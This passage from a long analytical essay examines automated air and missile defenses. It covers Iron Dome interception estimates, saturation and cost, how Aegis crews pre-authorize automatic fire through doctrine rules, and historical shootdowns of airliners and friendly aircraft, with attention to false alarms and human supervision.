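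Postol studied photographs and videos of interceptions, along with insurance claims. He inferred from the Tamirs' direction of approach and design that few could have destroyed a warhead. He credited Israel's low casualties to shelters, early warning and the small size of the rockets. Another analyst, Richard Lloyd, used a similar method and estimated a success rate of 30 to 40 percent. Defenders of the system answered that amateur footage is too poor for such conclusions and that the Israeli military has better recordings. But outsiders cannot check those recordings. Bellingcat's *Don't Doubt the Iron Dome* (2016) counted Postol among the "non-experts", which is a weak reply because he had studied the Patriot missile's disputed record in the 1991 Gulf War.

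Armstrong avoided the footage altogether and looked at damage on the ground. Shelters save people but not buildings, while interceptors protect both. If interceptors work, insurance claims for property should therefore fall along with casualties. In the 2006 Lebanon war, before Iron Dome existed, Israelis filed 6.7 claims per arriving rocket. The figure was 2.9 in 2012 and 1.2 in 2014. The rockets of 2006 carried bigger warheads, so Armstrong also adjusted for the area that a blast affects, which grows with the two-thirds power of the explosive's mass. For 2014 the calculation is

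(1.162 / 6.714) × (8.874 / 6.048) ≈ 0.25

where the first fraction compares claims per rocket and the second compares average blast areas. Claims were thus 75 percent lower than one would expect without interceptors. Measured against the Gaza war of 2008–09 instead, they were 59 percent lower. Armstrong concludes that Iron Dome stopped 59 to 75 percent of all dangerous rockets in 2014. For 2012, he finds 32 percent at most and possibly no effect at all.

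His percentages include rockets aimed at places that no battery covered, so they can be lower than the official rate without contradicting it. The official rate also depends on which rockets are counted. INFORMS, a society for operations research, gives the military's 2014 rate as 83 percent of rockets bound for urban areas and 92 percent of those Iron Dome fired at. A rocket that hits a town without being fired at lowers only the first number. If the computer mistakes a harmless rocket for a threat and a Tamir destroys it, the interception still counts as a success, even though it protected nobody.

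Postol's estimate of 5 percent is very hard to reconcile with the damage figures for 2014. His doubts about 2012 look better founded, especially since the military counted 58 hits on urban areas that year and the Israeli police counted 109. However, Armstrong's method is indirect and depends on Israeli government data. It also cannot fully separate the effect of interceptors from the effect of worse-aimed rockets.

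### Saturation and cost

Even an accurate battery has a limited number of missiles ready to fire. Attackers can exploit this through saturation, which means sending more weapons at once than the defense can engage. In *Modeling short-range ballistic missile defense and Israel's Iron Dome system*, Armstrong found that performance can depend heavily on the size of the salvo and that systems with high interception rates are more "fragile" when overloaded.

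Suppose a battery has 60 interceptors, fires one at each threatening rocket and stops 90 percent of the rockets it engages. If 60 threatening rockets arrive, six get through. If 80 arrive, the battery has no interceptors left for the last 20, so 26 get through, more than four times as many. A battery that stops only half the rockets it engages would let through 30 in the first case and 50 in the second, a much smaller proportional increase. Crews sometimes fire more than one interceptor at a rocket to improve the odds of stopping it, but this uses up the interceptors sooner in a large salvo. With two per rocket, the battery could engage only 30 of the first 60, and the other 30 would get through.

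On October 7, 2023, Hamas fired several thousand rockets while Israel had fewer than 1,000 interceptors ready in the field, according to a statement by Raytheon, a US partner in the program, quoted by AFCEA. Intercepting only the rockets that threaten populated areas narrows that gap. The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest* estimates that about a third of the rockets in an earlier round of fighting reached Israel and threatened populated areas. At that rate, about 1,000 of every 3,000 rockets would be threats, enough to use up every ready interceptor even if crews fired only one at each.

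Selection also keeps the cost down. CSIS puts the price of a Tamir interceptor at roughly $40,000 to $50,000. At the higher price, one interceptor for each of the 800 threats of 2014 would cost $40 million, compared with $225 million for all 4,500 projectiles. Actual spending was higher. Armstrong divided the money budgeted for new interceptors by the number of successful interceptions and got about $306,000 per rocket intercepted. A rocket costs far less than that, but Patel argues that the cost of interception should be compared with the damage the rocket would have done. This is a good argument for firing at a rocket that is about to hit an apartment building, but a battery can still run out of interceptors.

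Selection also saves fewer interceptors as rockets become more accurate. The share of arriving rockets that threatened populated areas rose from 24 percent in 2014 to 36 percent in 2021 and about 40 percent in a later round, although these shares depend partly on where Israel draws its zones. Patel warned that Israel's enemies can now add navigation systems to their rockets very cheaply. If a rocket can change course, the computer can no longer reliably calculate where it will land from its path so far.

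## How Aegis crews authorize automatic fire in advance

Phalanx has built-in tests, and its crew can adjust only the limits. Aegis, the main air defense system of American cruisers and destroyers, lets each crew write its own rules about which targets the computer may engage and how much it may do without an order. The Navy calls these rules doctrine and each if-then rule a doctrine statement. A captain who activates such a statement for automatic fire is using pre-delegation.

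Aegis connects a ship's radar, computers and weapons. Its radar searches, tracks and guides missiles at the same time and can follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). A computer called Command and Decision merges the data from several sensors into one track for each object. A separate weapon control system then calculates when to launch and where the interceptor will meet the target, according to NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering and shipbuilding command. Young's *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (1992) reports that the designers also linked these controls to the ship's weapons against other ships and submarines. They tested nearly all of it together on land first, which was unusual at the time.

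As Work explained, Aegis has automatic modes because of large raids. Phillips, writing in *Battle Group Operations* two years before the first Aegis cruiser entered service, describes a missile fired from 100 nautical miles away at three times the speed of sound. It arrives in about three minutes. In that time the defenders must complete the engagement sequence and decide which ship will shoot, so that several don't waste missiles on the same target. A large raid could require several dozen such sequences at once. Much of this is area defense, but Aegis's fully automatic setting is meant mainly for a ship fighting for its own survival.

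### Four settings

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, describes how crews use this automation. Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS Ramage.

In the manual setting, a sailor engages each track directly. In Semi-Auto, the computer does part of the calculation of how to hit the target, and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the work, but a person must still act before the missile launches. Auto-Special is the only setting that works like Phalanx's automatic mode. The ship fires at any track that meets the rule's conditions unless the crew stops it.

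A ship can use different settings against different threats at the same time. One statement might set Auto SM for aircraft, which may carry civilians or friendly forces, while another sets Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

Galluch's crew demonstrated the settings in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute from choosing the target to launch. Semi-Auto cut that by more than half, and Auto-Special took a few seconds. Full automation therefore saves less than a minute against a single target, and Galluch told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active. He thinks manual control works well against one or two missiles but breaks down when a watch of ten or twelve people is directing fighters, shooting at patrol boats and launching a helicopter while cruise missiles come in from several directions.

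Crews therefore prepare two groups of statements. They use non-saturation doctrine when they have time to examine each track, and saturation doctrine when a raid would overwhelm them. Galluch grouped his saturation statements so that one button activated all of them.

### One rule and three tracks

The Navy does not publish its doctrine statements, but *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat system manuals, gives an idea of what they can test. The specification covers Navy combat systems in general, not only Aegis. It lists a threat's identity, course, speed, altitude and position relative to the defended zone. A ship can express position as range (distance) and bearing (direction). The specification also describes a function through which people enter doctrine to "adjust and select" the system's automatic reactions.

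The following rule is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that an enemy coast lies to the east of the ship.

- IF the track's identity is neither friendly nor civilian
- AND its range is under 20 kilometers
- AND its bearing is between 30 and 120 degrees
- AND its speed is between 200 and 1,000 meters a second
- AND its altitude is under 100 meters
- AND its course will bring it within 2 kilometers of the ship
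- THEN launch two missiles at it in Auto-Special.

| Test | Sea-skimming missile | Airliner | Friendly jet, transponder failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unknown: met | Civilian: not met | Unknown: met |
| Range | 19 km: met | 19 km: met | 19 km: met |
| Bearing | 75°: met | 75°: met | 75°: met |
| Speed | 300 m/s: met | 240 m/s: met | 250 m/s: met |
| Altitude | 5 m: met | 10,000 m: not met | 80 m: met |
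| Course | Toward the ship: met | Toward the ship: met | Toward the ship: met |
| Result | Ship fires | Ship holds fire | Ship fires |

The airliner fails two tests, so it would be safe even if its transponder were broken. Just after takeoff it might be below 100 meters, but it would be flying at perhaps 80 meters a second, too slow to trigger the rule.

The friendly jet is in danger because it is flying low and fast. In Ziezulewicz (2025), *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, a former destroyer commander says he would take an unknown track heading for the carrier at 10,000 feet and 340 knots (about 3,000 meters and 175 meters a second) to be an American F/A-18. A jet returning this way would be too high and too slow to meet the rule's conditions for automatic fire, but this protects the pilot only if the pilot flies as the rule's writer expected.

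The range limit also determines how long the crew has to correct a mistake. With an antenna 20 meters above the water, the missile comes over the radar horizon at 27.6 kilometers and reaches the 20-kilometer limit 25 seconds later. The jet, flying at 80 meters, appears at about 55 kilometers and takes 141 seconds to reach the same limit. The crew has more than two minutes to identify the jet and enter it as friendly, after which the rule no longer applies to it. Raising the limit to 25 kilometers would let the ship fire at the missile 17 seconds sooner, but would leave the crew only about nine seconds between detection and launch.

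The author could protect the jet by lowering the altitude limit to 30 meters. But at a range of 20 kilometers, an error of a tenth of a degree in the radar's elevation angle changes the measured altitude by 35 meters. A missile flying at 5 meters could then appear to be at 40, and the ship would not fire. The author could instead exclude a range of bearings as a corridor for returning aircraft, but a missile in that corridor would not trigger the rule either. The author could also order Auto SM while friendly aircraft are in the air, but then a person would have to act on every shot.

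### Who writes and tests the rules

According to Scharre, this work begins months before a deployment. A doctrine review board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis considers the ship's missions, the region and the intelligence on likely threats. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may need different statements from one bound for the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles differ. The board recommends statements to the captain, who approves them. To help crews with this work, the Navy's specification requires manuals to explain what the combat system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation, and when some of its equipment is out of order.

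Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless the captain delegates that authority in written orders to the tactical action officer, who leads the watch in the combat information center. These officers train for such decisions. The U.S. Navy describes a nine-week course for tactical action officers and three other Aegis watch positions, in which students spend at least 80 percent of their time fighting simulated battles.

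The crew first checks how the doctrine statements overlap, since two rules that are sensible separately may produce an unwanted result together. Then, when the ship reaches its area of operations, the crew runs the doctrine with the weapons disabled to see whether any local traffic would make the ship fire. These trials are a good way to find rules that would make the ship fire at fishing patrols or scheduled flights, but they can't show how the rules would work in a war, when aircraft and missiles share the sky in ways the crew has never seen.

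Simulation can fill only part of that gap. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, said in its report for 2019 that the Navy still needed an accredited simulation to properly assess how well the next version of its Aegis destroyers would defend themselves against a raid.

### The key

Whatever the setting, no weapon can fire until someone turns the key in the Fire Inhibit Switch, a hardware cutout. When the switch shows red or the key is out, the firing circuit has no power, so neither the computer nor a sailor can launch anything. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes the weapons live.

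In the simulator, the tactical action officer left the key at red after the crew activated Auto-Special. He turned it to green when a simulated threat was on the screen and Galluch gave the order, then back to red as soon as the missile had left. The computer prepared and launched the shot, but a person had in effect approved it. This works for one target, but in a raid the key would have to stay at green, and the ship would fire at every track that met the rule's conditions.

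An operator can still break off an engagement before launch, or press a button after launch to destroy the interceptor in flight. In the demonstration, the interceptor disappeared from the screen a few seconds after the order. This may be too slow at close range, where an interceptor can reach its target in six seconds. Turning the key back to red prevents further launches, but it disables all the ship's weapons, so a crew that did this to spare one doubtful track would also stop firing at the real missiles.

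### What a captain can settle beforehand

Months before a fight, a captain can have several experienced people check a rule for mistakes, and can change it after a test. With 9 to 15 seconds to decide on a shot, the captain can consult hardly anyone. The computer also applies the finished rule to the fifteenth track exactly as it did to the first, which people find difficult. The former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that identifying a couple of aircraft is hard, and that 15 aircraft with missiles and drones among them are "very, very hard".

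A decision made at the moment of firing is not always better than one made in advance. A captain ordered the shots that brought down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that another captain's order brought down an American fighter in December 2024. Scharre thinks an Aegis system following well-written doctrine would not have fired at the airliner.

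He also contrasts Aegis with the Army's Patriot as it was in 2003, when operators could choose among a few modes but had no part in writing the rules. Aegis doctrine records what the captain wants, while Patriot's automation reflected decisions its designers had made years before. Aegis crews can revise their rules for every deployment. That is a partial counterexample to a 2026 policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Hands on the Trigger*, which argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. It is only partial because a rule can use only the information that the ship's sensors and software provide, and the crew has much less influence over that.

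Some of this information is wrong. The former destroyer commander said that when a drone is at the same range and bearing as a friendly jet, the radar or the sailors can "swap tracks", giving each object the other's identity. The strike group's air defense commander can also impose an identity on a track through Link 16, the data link between ships and aircraft, even if another ship's crew disagrees. A doctrine statement tests the identity recorded in the computer, even if that identity is wrong.

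The radar can also show objects that don't exist. Crews in the Red Sea regularly see long streaks of clutter that look like something approaching at 780 knots and then vanish. That is about 400 meters a second, well within the speed limits of the illustrative rule. If the radar also placed the streak low, close and to the east, the ship would fire at nothing. Aegis filters out much of this clutter, but the officer warned that a crew used to dismissing it could dismiss a real missile, and no rule can respond to a missile that has no track.

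The amount of clutter and the distance at which the radar can detect a missile depend on conditions that nobody can know months ahead. CIMSEC, a maritime security organization, lists air and sea temperature, humidity, waves and wind among them. Sand in the air also matters, according to the former destroyer commander, so crews have to adjust the radar for their exact location.

Scharre points out that an enemy who finds a weakness in an automatic system can keep exploiting it until a person notices and changes the system. Under the illustrative rule, an enemy who worked out where the corridor for returning aircraft lay could send missiles down it. Testing against ordinary traffic would not reveal this weakness, because nobody in ordinary traffic is trying to get past the rule.

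### What crews did in the Red Sea

American ships have faced such an opponent in the Houthis since October 2023. Published accounts describe many of the engagements in detail but don't make clear which Aegis settings the ships used. Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment* quotes Commander Jeremy Robertson, captain of the destroyer USS Carney, as saying that engagements with ballistic missiles lasted "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds." Auto-Special is easily fast enough for that, but a practiced crew in one of the semi-automatic settings may be fast enough too, since Galluch's sailors needed less than half a minute in Semi-Auto.

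Some evidence suggests that people approved shots. Ziezulewicz describes sailors in the combat information center approving firing orders, and the Navy's investigation of the Gettysburg case treats the launch as the captain's decision. Neither account rules out automatic fire in other engagements.

The pace of the fighting did not always require automatic fire. In its best-known engagement, USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles over 10 hours, according to the U.S. Navy. That averages one target every 32 minutes, although some probably arrived close together.

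Drones are also poor targets for an automatic rule. An active-duty officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile coming out of Yemen is easy to recognize by its speed and origin, while drones "just act like airplanes". Most propeller-driven drones are too slow to trigger the illustrative rule, and a minimum speed low enough to include them would also include helicopters and light aircraft.

Fabey reports in *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations* that technicians on shore supported Carney's crew as it adjusted its use of Aegis to the missiles and drones it faced.

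## How air defenses come to shoot down airliners and friendly aircraft

Most aircraft over a war zone pose no danger to the defender, because they are airliners or belong to the defender or its allies. A system that misidentifies only a very small fraction of them as missiles can still make many such errors relative to the number of real attacks, because it tracks so many harmless aircraft.

### Why most alarms can be false

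Suppose an air defense follows 1,000 tracks, one of which is hostile. It raises an alarm for 99 percent of hostile tracks and 1 percent of harmless ones. On average that produces 0.99 correct alarms and 9.99 false ones, so only about 9 percent of the alarms are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of tracks that are hostile, *d* is the chance of an alarm for a hostile track and *f* is the chance of an alarm for a harmless one. If half of the tracks are hostile, 99 percent of the same system's alarms are real. A crew that has learned to trust its system during a raid would be badly wrong to trust it as much on a day with one missile and hundreds of aircraft.

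With stricter settings, the system raises fewer false alarms but misses more missiles. If it raised an alarm for 0.1 percent of harmless tracks and 90 percent of hostile ones, nearly half of its alarms would be real, but it would miss one missile in ten.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per sortie, Patriot would have raised about 410 false alarms. It actually fired on two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties, but those two cases made up 18 percent of its 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

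The Board points out that about 60 Patriot units were in the field, so they had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, we can expect even a very unlikely failure to happen.

A defense can mistake a particular aircraft for an enemy for reasons the arithmetic does not cover. In some cases the computer classified the aircraft wrongly, and in others people misread a correct display or lacked the data they needed to identify the aircraft. Several cases combine these problems.

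### Two airliners

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the recorded data show the plane taking off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17 a.m., climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code throughout. But the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed it was an F-14 fighter descending toward the ship.

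The crew had attached another aircraft's signal to the airliner. IFF equipment answers in several modes, including Mode II, which is military, and Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use. Bandar Abbas served both kinds of traffic. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an operator picked up a Mode II signal from a plane on the ground there and assigned it to the airliner. The ship also received the airliner's Mode III code, but Iranian military aircraft often transmitted both, so the officer in charge of air defense accepted the match. He had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor could not find the flight because the room was dark, the timetable crossed a time zone and the plane was late.

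The mistake about altitude may have come from a reused track number. According to an account quoted in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, a local site and so a weak source, Vincennes first followed the airliner as track 4474. The computer then matched it with a track from the frigate USS Sides, switched to the frigate's number, 4131, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. When Captain Will Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots. That was the Navy jet, while the airliner was climbing at 360 knots.

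Rogers ordered two missiles fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The plane was nine miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, and at 360 knots it would have reached the ship in about a minute and a half at most. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later said that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out an attack, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports. Rogers was treating the plane as hostile until someone proved otherwise, which is understandable in a gun battle but dangerous beside an airport with civilian flights. The crew of Sides judged the same aircraft harmless seconds before Vincennes fired, so the available data were good enough for a correct decision.

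The airliner would not have triggered an automatic rule like the illustrative one for sea-skimming missiles. It was too slow, at 360 knots (185 meters a second), and thousands of meters too high. The rule would have used the speed and altitude in the computer's own track, which were correct.

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 is a different case because the air defense crew's data were wrong. On January 8, 2020, hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defense unit shot down the airliner shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iranian investigators said that the unit had moved without realigning its radar, which put the airliner's direction off by more than 100 degrees, so an aircraft leaving Tehran seemed to be approaching the unit. A commander of the Revolutionary Guards said that the operator took it for a cruise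 missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. By Iran's account, he fired without permission. That account places most of the blame on one small crew, and Canada and Ukraine criticized it as incomplete. If it is accurate, a rule that tested course and direction would have used the same wrong bearing as the operator, although a check of speed or altitude could still have helped.

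### Two aircraft that Patriot took for missiles

On the night of March 22–23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base at Ali Al Salem, Kuwait, killing both of the plane's crew members. The battery's computer had misclassified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but its crews were sensibly allowed to defend themselves against such missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) therefore describes the shot as a permissible act of self-defense.

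An IFF reply could have exposed the mistake, but the Tornado's IFF failed. A British government report quoted by The Register (2004) linked the loss to that failure and to inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that might have helped them recognize the plane.

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could prepare an engagement but not fire. This precaution contributed to a second accident on April 2.

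According to Hawley, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. He either didn't know this or forgot it in the rush. A ballistic missile launched at 45 degrees from 100 kilometers away would land in a little under two and a half minutes, so he had at most that long to think.

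The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own radar to steer into its target. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor instead hit a nearby Navy F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain what they had engaged. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board judged the evidence with hindsight.

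In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol said that Patriot had no reason to shoot at any airplane because Iraq's air force was grounded. He was right, but a ban on shooting at airplanes would have saved neither aircrew, because the computer had classified both aircraft as missiles. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, an air defense crew needs strong evidence before accepting that a track is a missile.

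The Defense Science Board found three wider faults. Mode IV, the encrypted military form of IFF, had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defense systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack better than a war with 41,000 friendly sorties. The Board recommended repairing IFF, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control.

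Eight of Patriot's nine engagements with ballistic missiles succeeded, and the ninth probably did too. None of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. So Patriot's classification worked for the expected targets. After the second accident, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, required its specific permission for every shot, even in self-defense. Hawley considers that impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often too little time to ask. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign and, by luck, faced no more ballistic missiles.

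### When the identity data fail

More than twenty years later, the US Navy still had trouble recognizing its own aircraft. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman from a strike on Yemen. The ship's crew had mistaken a jet for an incoming missile, according to The Washington Times (2025). One missile destroyed a jet, and the other narrowly missed a second jet. TWZ reports that the second jet's crew felt their aircraft shake and watched the missile fall into the sea.

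The ship had several ways to identify the jets, but many of them were unreliable that night. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* describes repeated losses of the Link 16 data link, outdated IFF returns on the screens and missing displays for Mode 5, the newer encrypted form of IFF. Some IFF replies did not match the tracks in Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. The crew did not clearly understand which of these functions were working. When a ship's IFF is faulty, a missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, but a crew unaware of the fault may treat it as strong evidence.

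People elsewhere in the strike group knew the jets were coming back. A summary of the investigation from the Navy's U.S. Fleet Forces Command criticizes the lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group and the lack of "forceful backup" aboard, meaning nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough. The strike group had been in the Red Sea for only a week, and the Houthis had just answered its first strike with drones and anti-ship missiles, sooner than the crew expected.

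The sequence took about five minutes. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy had a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but that commanders saw the danger too late to use it. Five minutes is a long time in point defense, so lack of time was probably a smaller problem on Gettysburg than the faulty identity data and the crew's failure to question them.

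On March 2, 2026, three American F-15Es crashed in Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defenses. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says that one Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have shot down all three, though many people had taken CENTCOM's statement to mean a missile battery on the ground. The US Congressional Research Service lists all three as friendly-fire losses, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026).

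The case therefore reveals little about automatic fire, but it is good evidence of how hard it is to identify aircraft in a crowded sky. Iranian drones had just entered Kuwaiti airspace, and one had killed six American soldiers. Kuwaiti forces were on high alert, with aircraft, missiles and drones all in the air. Investigators were examining whether the jets' IFF had worked and whether the Kuwaitis knew their planned routes. Jamming and the many active radars may also have interfered with communications.

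### A hostile drone that nobody challenged

The opposite mistake is to treat a weapon as a friendly aircraft or ignore it. On January 28, 2024, a drone struck Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) treat the attack as a failure of discrimination, the task of telling real threats from everything else. They note that a friendly drone was returning at the time and that "no interceptor was fired."

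But the base had no interceptors. Four months earlier, the Army had refused its request for a system that could shoot down drones, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). The Army had only one available, and units at home were relying on it to train before deploying. Commanders also refused a request for a better radar. Tower 22 had electronic equipment meant to disrupt drones, but the crew did not use it, according to press coverage quoted in the Prairie Pundit blog post *How a killer drone attack went down* (2025).

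Accounts of what the crew saw have changed. Early reports suggested that they had mistaken the drone for an American one. In February 2024, The Hill's *Drone that killed US troops in Jordan likely evaded radars* reported an initial military assessment that it had probably flown too low for them to detect. The later Army investigation found that the radar had shown an unknown object heading for the base, but nobody had judged it a threat. The watch team and a powerful camera were following the friendly drone as it landed. The investigation's account is better because it drew on more evidence than the initial assessment. It indicates that the crew's attention was elsewhere, but does not show that they positively identified the attacking drone as friendly.

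The explosion came four minutes after the object appeared, according to Iran Times. The team had received a warning about militia threats roughly 90 minutes before, and the outpost's second-in-command had told them to "stay vigilant". Even without an interceptor, they could have ordered everyone to take cover. Weak evidence was enough to justify an alarm, because a false one would only have disturbed the soldiers' sleep. Israel's Home Front Command can already warn the public within seconds of a radar detection, without a person in the chain, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant. But a system that can safely sound an alarm without human approval may still be too unreliable to fire that way.

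### How operators become monitors

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He argues that automation had turned its operators from controllers into monitors, who mostly watched a computer do the work but had to step in when it went wrong. An Army general who asked for help after the accidents described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are poor at this job. They cannot stay alert for hours while nothing happens, and they lose track of the wider situation. They notice unusual events late and need time to understand them. Their skills also fade because they seldom practice them.

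Patriot's history made this worse because its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Harmless aircraft don't fly there, and in a nuclear war the defender would accept large risks to stop a warhead. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where far more things can cause errors. Hawley's early studies found its automatic mode too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When Patriot first entered service, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

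In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in its system, and it then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. Hawley described the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the accidents of 2003, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in Iraq.

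An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) supports part of Hawley's argument. According to the briefing, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft. Hawley adds that crews learned drills by rote and that the Army taught them to trust the system without question. He writes that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system."

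An operator who checks alarms independently could make them much more reliable. In the example with 1,000 tracks, about 9 percent of the computer's alarms are real. If an operator checks each alarm using different information, and is also right 99 percent of the time about both hostile and harmless tracks, about 91 percent of the alarms the operator confirms would be real. If the operator merely accepts the computer's classification, the figure stays at 9 percent.

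The Defense Science Board's recommendation to give Patriot operators more control therefore covers only part of the problem. Hawley thinks it may be unreasonable to ask anyone to supervise such a complex system reliably. Bode and Watts say that meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, to understand the situation around them, and to be able to question the system's choices. They add that strict training is necessary but will not remove the limits of human control.

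Hawley's evidence comes mostly from long experience, research on automation in other fields and two accidents. He does not compare well-trained Patriot crews with poorly trained ones. However, the 1992 warning came before the accidents, which makes it more convincing than an explanation written afterward. The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

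He wants to keep automatic mode. A large raid of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who approve each shot, and operators who distrust a good system can also do harm by holding it back. He wants experience to teach crews when they can rely on automatic mode and when they need to look more closely.

### Who decided to fire

One objection to Hawley is that people made the final decision in most shootdowns of airliners. Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported in 1988 that the investigation of Iran Air 655 blamed the operators and cleared Aegis. By Iran's account, the operator who shot down Flight 752 also decided on his own to fire. A missile crew in eastern Ukraine shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014, but its members have never publicly said what they thought they were shooting at. If people keep making this mistake, requiring their approval is a weak safeguard.

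| Incident | What the system showed | Who decided | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Climbing aircraft with a civilian code | The captain | People misread correct data |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | The Patriot crew, relying on the system | Wrong classification; IFF failed |
| Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile that did not exist | The computer, after an order to ready the launchers | False track; the director forgot or did not know the mode |
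| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Aircraft in the wrong direction | The operator | Misaligned radar; wrong human reading |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Tracks with unreliable identity data | The captain | Missing identity data; nobody stopped the mistake |

The objection is strongest for Iran Air 655, where the computer had the right altitude and speed and the crew did not use them. This is why Scharre's view that a well-written Aegis rule would have spared the airliner is convincing. But the same reasoning does not apply to the Navy pilot killed in 2003, because the computer reported a missile that wasn't there and someone needed to question the report. If Gettysburg had been in automatic mode, its computer would have had the same faulty identity data as the captain. It might not have fired on the jets if its rules set narrow enough limits on altitude and speed, but it could not have recognized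 them as friendly from replies it did not receive.

The record of airliner shootdowns is also a poor test of automatic mode, because crews have good reason to avoid that mode when harmless aircraft are around. The captain of USS Stark avoided it with Phalanx for this reason. A fair comparison of people and computers would have to count the airliners that flew safely past each, and nobody has published such a count.

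## Why automatic fire is accepted for short-range defense

Patriot batteries killed three friendly airmen in 2003, but the United States did not give up automatic fire. In 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which makes automatic short-range defense easier to approve than most other autonomous weapons. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Phalanx in automatic mode fits that definition.

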